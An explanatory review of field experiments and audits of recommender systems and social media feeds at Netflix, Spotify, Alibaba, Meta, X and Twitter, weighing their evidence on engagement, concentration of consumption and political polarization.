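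It is hard to separate the effect of a recommendation from the viewer's existing tastes. Netflix recommends a documentary about Rome to people who like history, so they would watch it more than others even if the recommendation had no effect. But Netflix's recommendations are partly random, so of two viewers with similar viewing histories, one may see the documentary recommended and the other may not. The researchers treated these differences as a natural experiment.

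The researchers then checked the model against a real experiment. For five weeks, Netflix displayed a different category of titles, such as films or unscripted shows, more prominently to each of eight groups of about a million users. The researchers measured what people watched instead of the titles that became less prominent, including whether they watched nothing on Netflix. The model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the measured shifts in viewing. This is good evidence that the model handles small changes, but replacing the whole algorithm is a much larger change, so the estimates below are less certain than that correlation suggests.

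| Replacement for the current system | Engagement | Concentration (HHI) | Inequality (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |

Engagement here is the chance that a subscriber watches something on a given day. The HHI, or Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of each title's share of viewing. It would be 0.1 if ten titles had equal shares and 0.2 if five did. A 42.5 percent rise is therefore like cutting the number of equally popular titles by 30 percent. The HHI depends mostly on the biggest titles, while the Gini coefficient, which hardly changes, reflects inequality across the whole catalog.

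By these estimates, matrix factorization would provide three-quarters of the engagement that the current system adds over random recommendations. The researchers used a basic, untuned version. A tuned one might do better, so the 4 percent may overstate how much Netflix has gained from newer methods.

### Targeting and exposure

People might watch recommended titles simply because they are on the home page. To see how much this matters, Zielnicki and colleagues compared how likely a viewer is to watch a title Netflix recommends to them with how likely an average viewer is to watch it without a recommendation. They divided the difference into three parts. Selection, which is how much more likely the first viewer was to watch the title anyway, accounts for 51.3 percent. Exposure, the increase that a recommendation would produce in an average viewer, accounts for 6.8 percent. Targeting, the additional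 increase among people Netflix chose for the title, accounts for the remaining 41.9 percent.

The following numbers are invented but roughly fit these proportions. Out of 1,000 average viewers, 1 would watch a certain title without a recommendation and 3 would watch it with one. Out of 1,000 viewers Netflix picks for the title, 16 would watch it without a recommendation and 30 with one. The gap between 1 and 30 is 29 viewers, of which selection accounts for 15 (16 − 1), exposure for 2 (3 − 1) and targeting for the remaining 12.

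Of the 29 views, 15 would have happened without the recommendation. It causes the other 14, and 12 of those depend on showing the title to the right people, which supports the researchers' conclusion that most of the gain comes from targeting. They also found that moderately popular titles benefit most from targeting. Nearly everyone is a plausible viewer for a big hit, and the smallest titles may be too niche to target well.

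The estimated split depends on the assumption that a given title in a given position gets the same bonus for every viewer. Under this assumption, targeted viewers respond more only because they were already closer to choosing the title. If some people follow recommendations much more readily than others, the true split could be different.

### Why 80 percent of viewing isn't 80 percent dependence

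*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that recommendations drive about 80 percent of viewing on Netflix, which came to 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026. The 80 percent figure seems to come from a paper Netflix published in 2015. Even if it is still accurate, it is hard at first to reconcile with the estimate that random recommendations would reduce engagement by only 16 percent.

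Much of the gap probably exists because people use recommendations as a shortcut. A subscriber who wants to see the new season of a crime series will click on it if it is on her home page and search for it if it isn't. The click counts as viewing from recommendations, but she would have watched the series either way. The figures also measure different things. Someone who watches one episode instead of three has cut her hours by two-thirds, but she still counts as engaged that day. The simulation also left the "Continue Watching" row unchanged, so people halfway through a series could keep watching it.

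The true loss could be larger than 16 percent. Zielnicki and colleagues point out that their bonus reflects people's trust in Netflix's current recommendations, and that people would probably trust random ones less. But subscribers might offset some of the loss by searching more, as Alibaba's customers did.

Netflix employees wrote most of this research. The first study had six authors. Five worked for the company and held a financial stake in it, and the sixth, Guy Aridor, was a paid contractor. The second study also had six authors, all of whom worked for Netflix during the project. Their access made the research possible, but it also means the evidence mostly concerns outcomes that matter to the company. Zielnicki and colleagues say they are measuring the value of recommendations to the firm, and they decline to make precise claims about the value to viewers.

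### Two months of improvements

In the second study, which ran for 60 days between February and April 2025, Netflix gave some subscribers a frozen version of its recommender, while others got every improvement its engineers released. The experiment included 8,559,252 people. The improvements were routine, such as new training methods and different weights for plays and "thumbs up" ratings, and none aimed to promote titles of a particular popularity.

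Subscribers with the improved system watched on 0.21 percent more days and for 0.37 percent more hours. For people who would otherwise have watched on 20 of the 60 days, the increase in days amounts to one extra day of viewing for every 24 people. The share of viewing sessions that began with a recommended title rose by 0.5 percent. These effects are tiny for any individual, but Aridor and colleagues note that the increase in viewing days is about 5 percent of the estimated gain over matrix factorization, which they treat as ten years of progress, and it took only two months.

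Viewing also moved away from the most popular 5 percent of titles, mostly toward those between the 50th and 95th percentiles of popularity. The bottom half of the catalog gained almost nothing. Concentration, measured by the HHI, fell by 5.7 percent in what Netflix recommended but only 1.2 percent in what people watched.

Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which a recommender tries to find each person's favorite title and falls back on a hit when it can't. Suppose 500 of 1,000 viewers would most enjoy a hit, 400 a moderately popular title and 100 a niche one. The old system correctly identifies 60 percent of the second group and 10 percent of the third, and recommends the hit to everyone else:

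| | Old system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | 750 | 708 |
| Moderately popular title | 240 | 280 |
| Niche title | 10 | 12 |

The improved system identifies 70 percent of the people who prefer the moderately popular title and 12 percent of those who prefer the niche title. It recommends the hit to 42 fewer people, and 40 of them now get the moderately popular title. Some of those 40 would have ignored the hit and watched nothing, so total viewing rises too. The niche title gains little because few people prefer it and the system has too little data to find them. The researchers assume that moderately popular titles gain the most and give a mathematical argument for why this should hold in a mature system. The experiment confirms it for Netflix.

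It is less clear that people got more enjoyment from what they watched. Subscribers with the improved system gave 0.57 percent more positive ratings and watched 1.3 percent more titles for at least half an hour (or to the end, if shorter) on the first day. But they also started more titles, and the proportion that got a positive rating fell slightly. The researchers think this is because people were less eager to see the extra titles in the first place. The improvements seem to have helped people find more things worth watching, without making the average choice any better.

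### Do recommenders concentrate consumption?

Researchers have disagreed for about two decades over whether recommenders favor hits or help obscure products find an audience. Some also predicted that the most and least popular products would both gain at the expense of those in between, but the opposite happened in the Netflix experiment.

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing recommenders with different baselines. Yuan and colleagues report that when Alibaba stopped using personal data, the 1,000 products it showed most often took up almost 90 percent of home page views. Compared with a list of bestsellers, personalization will almost always seem to increase variety. The estimate for matrix factorization is more informative because that method is personalized, yet it would still concentrate Netflix viewing nearly as much as a popularity list. Simulations that find popularity bias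 in older algorithms may therefore be accurate for those algorithms but not for newer ones.

The answer also depends on whether researchers look at each person or at everyone together. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) studied 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, their home screens showed a "Podcasts to Try" row near the top. For one group, software chose the ten podcasts based on each person's music history. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their sex, age group and country.

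Personalization increased podcast plays by 29 percent. The entire increase came from more people trying podcasts, since those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer. Among people who played at least one podcast, each person's variety of categories was 11.5 percent lower, and differences between listeners were 6 percent greater.

Suppose four people each split their listening evenly between comedy and news. After personalization, two listen only to comedy and two only to news. Each person's listening is less varied, and the four are less alike, but comedy and news each still get half the plays. Holtz and colleagues call the difference between listeners a form of aggregate diversity, but it doesn't show whether total listening has become less concentrated. Their result is therefore not the exact reverse of the diversity paradox from the simulations, where individuals' choices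 became more varied while total demand shifted toward fewer products.

A 2019 field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar did find something like the paradox. Introducing a recommender reduced aggregate diversity, while individual variety stayed the same or rose. Holtz and colleagues suggest that the algorithms, settings and measures all contributed to the difference in results. The baseline may also matter, because Lee and Hosanagar studied the introduction of recommendations, while the Spotify team compared two kinds. Together, the experiments suggest that a good personalized system spreads attention more widely than a popularity list does. They provide much less evidence about how it compares with what people would find by themselves.

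The effects in the Spotify experiment also faded quickly after it ended. Two weeks of narrower recommendations changed what people played at the time, but apparently not what they looked for afterward. This is some evidence that a short exposure doesn't reshape people's tastes, though years of use still might.

### When more use is the wrong result

In 2022 one of China's largest short-video apps ran a campaign to get people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips reminding viewers that it was late. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app raised these clips' ranking scores for a random tenth of its users until each had received one. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analyzed a sample of 200,000 users, half of them from the group with boosted clips.

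The campaign backfired. During the week it ran, the boosted group's use between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75 percent and its total use by 2.18 percent, though only 18 percent of the group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the others. Eight weeks later, the group's late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted, so it had little data on how they would respond to more. In their account, the reminder clips provided that data, and the software adjusted those users' feeds. Consistent with this, the feeds shifted toward categories that fans of celebrity videos already tended to see, and the shift lasted after the boost ended. Jiang's simulations showed a similar risk, since occasionally showing random items could lead a system to ones that hooked the user faster.

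The experiment shows convincingly that the boost increased use, but the reason is less certain. Over the following eight weeks, the share of games in people's feeds grew by 3.9 percent and the share of celebrity entertainment by 0.6 percent. People who stay up later may watch more gaming videos, so the extra use may have partly caused the changes in the feed. Users also played a larger proportion of what the app showed them in almost every category, so their behavior may have changed along with the software's.

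If the explanation is right, the app's personalization improved in the same sense as Netflix's did, because it predicted more accurately what people would watch. But the campaign was meant to help people sleep. Some of them may have been glad to find videos they liked and others probably regretted it in the morning, but the usage data look the same in both cases.

### From lost use to need

A drop in use when personalization gets worse is also hard to interpret. If Netflix went back to a popularity list and people watched on 12 percent fewer days, some would miss evenings they would have enjoyed, while others would go for a walk or read a novel and be just as happy. To measure need from lost use, researchers would have to know what people did instead and how much they valued it.

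Most of these experiments also replace one recommender with another. Alibaba's customers whose recommendations didn't use personal data still had a home page full of suggestions, and so did the Spotify users in the comparison group. Even Netflix's random titles would be suggestions. The results therefore show only the part of recommendations' value that comes from personalizing them.

*How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search?* comes closer to testing the effect of recommendations as a whole, because its field experiment at an online retailer varied whether shoppers got any product recommendations. The researchers attribute the benefits to lower prices and a better fit with shoppers' tastes, which are better evidence than clicks that shoppers gained. The benefits were larger for products whose prices and appeal vary a lot, where choosing well takes more work. Shoppers who got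 recommendations also used the site's other search tools less. Those tools could partly serve the same purpose, though shoppers seem to have gotten better results with recommendations.

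## Experiments that change social media feeds

Alibaba and Netflix measured what people clicked on, bought and watched. Other researchers have changed people's social media feeds and then asked them what they believed and how they felt. Most of these experiments are about American politics, because critics have long suspected that feeds make people more extreme and hostile.

Researchers usually measure hostility as affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. People rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who rates her own party 75 and the other 35 has a gap of 40 degrees, about the average in a 2024 sample of American social media users.

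### Facebook and Instagram without the algorithm

During the 2020 US election campaign, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and left others on the usual algorithmic one. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report that people with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active there.

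Some of that time went to other apps. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that use over the whole study rose by 2.19 hours on TikTok (about 1.5 minutes a day) and 5.63 hours on YouTube (about 4 minutes a day). Both apps rank videos by predicted interest, so people who lost one recommender partly replaced it with others.

On Facebook, the chronological feed also showed people more political content, and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher. Uncivil content fell by almost half. The share of posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 percent, and the share from sources on the other side fell from 20.7 to 18.7 percent. Moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences supplied a larger share.

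The researchers had predicted that the chronological feed would reduce polarization, people's knowledge of the campaign, and their participation in it, but they found no significant change in any of these. Two other experiments in the same project, one that removed reshared posts and one that cut exposure to like-minded sources by about a third, also left polarization unchanged.

Guess and colleagues suggest that three months may have been too short. They also point out that participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds and kept posting in response to them. The changes in content may also have offset one another, since seeing fewer insults might make people like the other party more, while seeing more dubious news might make them like it less.

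The participants were also unusual. Meta recruited them with invitations at the top of their feeds, and nearly 200,000 people joined, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*. Iyer reports that in the experiment on reshared posts, only 1.3 percent of people who saw the invitation agreed to take part, and the control group spent 73 percent more time on Facebook than the average monthly user. The researchers weighted their results to resemble the wider population, but weighting can't correct for differences in traits they didn't measure.

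### What Meta changed during the study

Facebook's algorithm changed while the experiment ran. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the feed to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. Guess and colleagues didn't report these changes, although about 50 of the experiment's 90 days came after election day.

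Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta to estimate how much the emergency changes mattered. From election day until early March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24 percent lower than usual. In the experiment, the algorithmic feed had shown 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, or about 59 posts for every 100. If the emergency changes had removed 24 percent of what the algorithm would normally have shown, the normal figure would be about 78 posts, and the gap would shrink from 41 percent to 22 percent.

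That calculation probably overstates the correction, because the emergency changes covered only part of the experiment. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi's team used ratings of news outlets, while Guess's team counted posts by anyone with two or more reports against them. But false claims may have surged after the election, in which case 24 percent understates the effect of the changes.

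Guess and colleagues acknowledge that switching people to a different alternative to Facebook's usual ranking might have changed the results, but the criticism is about the algorithmic feed they used for comparison. The criticism weakens the finding that Facebook's algorithm reduces untrustworthy content. Its implications for the null result on attitudes are less clear. If the emergency changes made the algorithmic feed calmer, the experiment may have missed some harm that the ordinary algorithm does.

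The researchers had registered their plans in advance, so Meta could know what they would measure, but the company didn't have to announce changes to its ranking. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a platform could exploit this arrangement to improve its image, but they don't show that Meta did. Michael Wagner, the project's outside observer, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

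### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X lets users choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following", so researchers can compare the two without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov in the summer of 2023 and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed. About seven weeks later, 4,965 of them completed a second survey. About 85 percent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

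Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24 percent used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore run two experiments at once. Among people who started on the chronological feed, they compared those who switched the algorithm on with those who left it off. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, they compared those who switched it off with those who kept it. The table gives the effects in percentage points:

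| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

In this table, all the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. The policy outcome measures how much people prioritized issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and its scores move in steps of a third, or about 33 points. The average would therefore rise 4.7 points if about 14 in every 100 people moved up one step and the rest stayed put.

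Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on shifted the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The 95 percent confidence interval, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.04 to 0.21. Partisanship, affective polarization and well-being didn't change.

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect, and a small sample doesn't explain this. The study had 3,759 people who started on the algorithmic feed, compared with 1,206 who started on the chronological one. The published figures imply a confidence interval that excludes any liberal shift larger than about 0.03 standard deviations, so switching the algorithm off didn't undo the effect that switching it on had on other people.

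### What the algorithm showed them

Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds, algorithmic and chronological. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed had a smaller share of posts from news organizations (11.3 percent, compared with 26.7 percent) and larger shares from political activists (27.3 percent, compared with 21.5 percent) and entertainment accounts (51.6 percent, compared with 42.4 percent).

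The political tilt was smaller. Conservative posts rose from 14.6 to 17.1 percent of the feed and liberal posts from 32 to 33 percent, so even the algorithmic feed had almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, partly because 46 percent of participants were Democrats and 21 percent were Republicans. An audit of Twitter years before Elon Musk bought the company also found that its algorithm favored right-wing content.

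Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm promoted engaging posts that happened to be conservative at that time and place. This is plausible because the promoted posts had many more likes. But the researchers observed only what the algorithm selected, so they can't distinguish this explanation from a deliberate preference for conservative content.

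### Why switching it off may change so little

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, which they then keep following. Suppose a woman follows 200 accounts, and the algorithmic feed introduces her to ten conservative activists, whom she also follows. If she returns to the chronological feed, she will still see the activists' posts. Switching off the algorithm therefore stops new suggestions but doesn't undo the effects of earlier ones.

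The data fit this explanation. People who switched the algorithm on became 0.18 standard deviations more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. By the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 60 percent higher in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Switching the algorithm off led to no significant change in the kinds of accounts its longtime users followed.

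The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the shift in attitudes. Fewer than 290 people in each of the two groups that started on the chronological feed shared their account names, so the 3.7-point difference in how many followed any conservative account amounts to about ten people. These extra follows can hardly explain the whole shift in a group of 1,206. People who switched the algorithm on were still using it when they took the final survey, so the posts it showed them may have been enough to shift their attitudes.

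Persistence could also come from the beliefs themselves. Someone who has become convinced that the investigations into Trump are unfair may not change her mind just because she sees fewer posts about them. To separate these explanations, researchers could switch the algorithm on for some people, switch it off weeks later, and restore the original list of followed accounts for a random half of them. If only that half's views moved back, the followed accounts would explain the persistence.

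The two starting groups also differed. Users have to choose the chronological feed deliberately, and the quarter who had done so were somewhat older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other and got similar results, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to it. Switching the algorithm on may therefore have affected these people differently from how it affected everyone else years earlier.

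The results also come from one platform at one time. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed, though the researchers say their sample is too small to test such differences reliably. X has since rebuilt its ranking system around the Grok-based model, so the 2023 findings don't show whether the current feed shifts users' political views, or in which direction.

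### How outsiders can re-rank a feed

Experiments that compare a platform's two feeds test only the options the company offers. Researchers can test others with a browser extension, a small program that participants install in a browser such as Chrome. When a participant opens X, the extension intercepts the batch of posts sent by the company's servers before they appear. It sends their text to the researchers' server, where software scores each post and reorders the batch. The browser then displays the reordered posts as if they had come from X that way.

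The control group's posts take the same route but come back in their original order, so any delay affects both groups equally. Participants are also less likely to guess what is happening than people who switch from "Following" to "For you", who know which feed they are on. In one such experiment, 74 percent of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience.

Browser extensions don't work in phone apps, where most social media use takes place. They also can't access all of the platform's posts, so researchers who want to add posts to a feed have to collect those posts themselves.

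### Reducing and increasing hostile posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used this method on X before the 2024 election. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. It flagged posts with at least four, and these made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

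The study lasted ten days, and feeds were unchanged for the first three. For the next seven, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some participants. In a parallel experiment, it added flagged posts collected from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in the experiment that reduced hostile posts.

The day after the study ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, and people who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Both estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. But opposite changes to the feed moved feelings in opposite directions, which supports both results.

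The extension cut exposure to flagged posts by 91 percent in one experiment and raised it by 23 percent in the other, but feelings changed by about the same amount in both. Adding a hostile post may affect feelings more than removing one, perhaps because the researchers inserted posts that matched the participant's own politics. The confidence intervals are wide, so this pattern could also be due to chance.

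Short surveys inside the feed found changes in mood as well. On a scale from 0 to 100, anger fell by about 5 points among people who saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 among those who saw more. Sadness followed the same pattern, changing by about 4 points. Neither emotion differed significantly in the survey after the study, so these effects probably didn't last.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement and infer that any true effect would be small, but their figures don't quite justify this. In the experiment that added hostile posts, people reposted 1.07 percent of what they saw, compared with 0.52 percent in the control group. This roughly twofold difference was not statistically significant, so the study can't rule out an effect that a company would care about.

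All the participants were Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds contained at least 5 percent political content. That minimum excluded about a quarter of otherwise eligible people. The experiment therefore measured one week of effects on people who see plenty of politics in their feeds.

### Five rankers over six months

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer experiment, from September 2024 to February 2025, to test whether such effects last. They held a competition for ranking algorithms that might reduce social conflict, chose three entries and added two of their own. A browser extension then used one of the five algorithms to rank each treated participant's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X, while a control group kept the usual rankings.

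| Ranker | What it did | Polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed, for example, compassion or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042 | −0.016 | +0.48 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064 | +0.36 |
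| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that software expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044 | −0.068 | +0.19 |

Across all five rankers, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Every ranker's estimate is negative, but only those for "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" are statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to show that any ranker beat another. The index combines the feeling thermometer with questions about having friends in each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, a change that is significant only at the 10 percent level.

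Stray and colleagues compare this with the long-term rise in affective polarization in the United States, which has averaged about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades. At that rate, a reduction of 1.5 degrees would undo two and a half years of the increase. The comparison is fair, but it makes the effect sound larger than it would feel, since more than 96 percent of the gap remained.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. They answered questions about whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly or seen something they considered bad for the world. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers account for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing and that these rankers may have displaced posts people valued. The team adds in a Prosocial Ranking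 Challenge blog post about the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, that it hadn't tested the rankers on users first.

The evidence that users had worse experiences is statistically stronger than the evidence that polarization fell. The team had planned to examine ten main outcomes, and testing that many makes it more likely that some will look significant by chance. Under a strict correction for this, the decline in experience would still be significant, but the fall in polarization would not. That correction may be too strict, however, because the researchers designed four of the five rankers specifically to reduce polarization.

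The experiment found no significant overall effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, or beliefs about the other party's support for it. Even Add News didn't improve people's knowledge of the news. Trust in other people rose slightly.

### Time spent and people lost

Average time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (about 7 percent) and 0.2 minutes on Reddit (about 11 percent), but rose by 0.32 minutes on X (about 11 percent). These changes are only 12 to 22 seconds, but participants averaged just 5.5, 1.8 and 3 minutes a day, approximately, on the three sites in the browser. The team says it doesn't know why X differed from the others.

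The headline figures may not describe all five rankers. They match the supplement's results for the two bridging rankers alone to within about a thousandth of a minute. Across all five, time on X rose by a simple average of only 0.13 minutes, and Diverse Approval cut it by half a minute. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic best supports the claim that a feed can reduce polarization without losing engagement, because it reduced polarization with almost no change in total time across the three sites.

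Many people dropped out. More than 250,000 began the screening survey, 17,095 installed the extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the analysis. Only 3,739 completed the final survey, while the team had planned for up to 12,000. Some people may have left because they misunderstood when they would be paid. Dropout didn't differ detectably between the rankers and the control group, so it probably didn't cause the differences between them. But the results come from people willing to let researchers watch and alter their feeds for months, and may not hold for others.

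The extension also reached only a small part of what participants saw. It recorded an average of about 8.5 minutes a day across the three sites, while half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. People may overestimate their use, but most of it probably took place on phones and on other platforms. The same ranker could have a larger effect if it also ranked the feeds in the phone apps.

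### Why the results differ

The Meta and X experiments both found that moving people off an algorithmic feed left their political attitudes unchanged. Only the X experiment also moved people onto one. If algorithms have most of their effect early, by shaping whom people follow or what they come to believe, Meta's researchers started too late to detect it. Stanford Graduate School of Business similarly cautions that the null result doesn't show that social media never created polarization in the past.

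Experiments in which people leave a platform offer some support for this idea. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who gave up Facebook in 2018 became less polarized, and that people who gave it up before the 2020 election reported slightly less support for Trump, though the latter result did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance. Deactivation removes both the algorithm and the accounts people follow, but also the rest of the platform.

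Researchers don't yet know whether the early effects explain Facebook's results. People on Facebook mostly connect with friends and relatives, so an algorithm there may have less influence over whose posts they see than it does on X. To find out, researchers would need to study people who are new to Facebook or have never used its algorithmic feed.

Replacing an algorithm with a chronological feed also changes many kinds of posts at once. On Facebook, it brought fewer uncivil posts and more untrustworthy ones, so the net effect on how people felt about the other party could easily be close to zero. Piccardi's extension changed only one kind of post. The null result from Meta and the positive result from X are compatible because a feed's content can affect hostility even if the default algorithm is no worse overall than a chronological feed.

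This also limits what we can conclude about existing algorithms from the re-ranking experiments. Piccardi and colleagues argue that X probably already amplifies hostile posts, because political posts get more engagement than others. But their team also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. Their experiment shows that a feed can make people feel colder toward the other party, but not that X's own ranking does so. Gauthier's team found no such effect when people switched that ranking on.

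A few weeks of posts can shift someone's opinion of a criminal investigation that began a few months ago more easily than her party identification or her feelings about the other party, which usually rest on years of experience. Disagreement on the issues can also grow while feelings about the other party stay the same. This would have happened on X if Republicans and independents moved to the right while Democrats stayed where they were, as the smaller comparisons suggest.

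Comparing the sizes of these effects requires care for the same reason. Piccardi's 2.11 degrees is a change in warmth toward the other party, while the 1.5 degrees in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge is a change in the gap between warmth toward each party. About half of that change in the gap came from participants feeling cooler toward their own party, which few people would have chosen as a goal.

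All of these experiments changed the feeds of individuals while their friends, favorite accounts and local politicians carried on as before. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a whole platform adopted one of their rankers, because users who became less hostile would share less hostile posts and authors would adapt to what the ranking rewards. For example, if a change of 1 degree in one person led, through her posts, to a change of 0.2 degrees in the people who read her, an initial effect of 1.5 degrees would grow to almost 1.9 as it spread.

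Authors might also adapt in less welcome ways. If a ranker rewards compassion, some will write posts that sound compassionate but are as partisan as before, as authors on X learned to write posts that would draw replies. Users who find the new feed less rewarding could also move to another app, as some did when Meta removed their algorithmic feeds. An experiment on scattered individuals can't measure either response. Researchers would have to change the feeds of entire communities and leave those of comparable communities unchanged. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building similar rankers for Bluesky, a rival of X whose users can choose among feeds that outsiders design.

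## Audits of what feeds show

Researchers use algorithmic audits to find out what ordinary feeds promote. They record what a deployed system shows to different people and look for patterns. Experiments that re-rank feeds don't provide this information.

### Three ways to audit a feed

Many audits use sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate users. Researchers might train one account on conservative videos and another on liberal ones, then record what the feed recommends to each. They control everything the accounts do, so a difference larger than the feed's normal randomness must come from the training.

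In a data donation study, real users give researchers their own records. European privacy law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them, and some TikTok users have shared their viewing histories this way. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study that used both donated histories and sock puppets. It found that only 30 to 50 percent of the videos TikTok showed were personalized to the user's interests and behavior. Donated histories show how people use an app, but researchers can't change one detail and see how the feed changes.

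A third method compares ordinary users with a random group whose feed stays chronological. This usually requires the company's cooperation. It lets researchers calculate an amplification ratio, which is the reach of some posts under the algorithm divided by their reach without it:

amplification ratio = share of algorithmic-feed users who see the posts ÷ share of chronological-feed users who see them

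Suppose 40,000 people have the algorithmic feed and 10,000 have the chronological one. If 6,000 of the first group and 1,000 of the second see at least one post from a certain party, the shares are 15 and 10 percent and the ratio is 1.5. Researchers often report this as 50 percent amplification, so 0 percent means equal reach and 100 percent means twice the reach.

### Political amplification on Twitter

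When Twitter began ranking its home feed by predicted interest in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of users on the chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group with a random 4 percent who had the ranked feed, measuring the reach of tweets from 3,634 national legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. Most of the team worked for Twitter.

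The algorithm amplified every major party, and in six of the seven countries it amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada, it amplified the Conservatives by 167 percent and the Liberals by 43 percent. In Britain, it amplified the Conservatives by 176 percent and Labour by 112 percent. Germany was the exception, with no significant difference between the two main parties. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones, contrary to the common belief that algorithms favor extremes.

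When the researchers calculated amplification for each politician separately, however, they found no significant link with party. The two results are compatible because politicians' audiences overlap, and a party's total reach counts each person once. Suppose each party has two politicians, and the algorithm doubles each politician's reach from 100 people to 200. If one party's politicians reach the same 100 people on the chronological feed but separate groups of 200 on the algorithmic one, the party's total reach rises from 100 to 400, an amplification of 300 percent. If the other party's politicians have separate audiences on both feeds, its total reach rises from 200 to 400, an amplification of 100 percent.

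The comparisons between parties are more informative than the absolute figures, because people tend to spend longer on an algorithmic feed and so would see more tweets from every party even if the algorithm didn't rank political tweets higher. The chronological group also saw tweets that other people had found through the algorithm and then shared, and Huszár and colleagues think this made the measured differences too small. They didn't establish why the right did better, but they suggest that parties may use Twitter differently.

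These results describe a system that X has since replaced, though the 2023 experiment on X also found a smaller tilt toward conservative posts.

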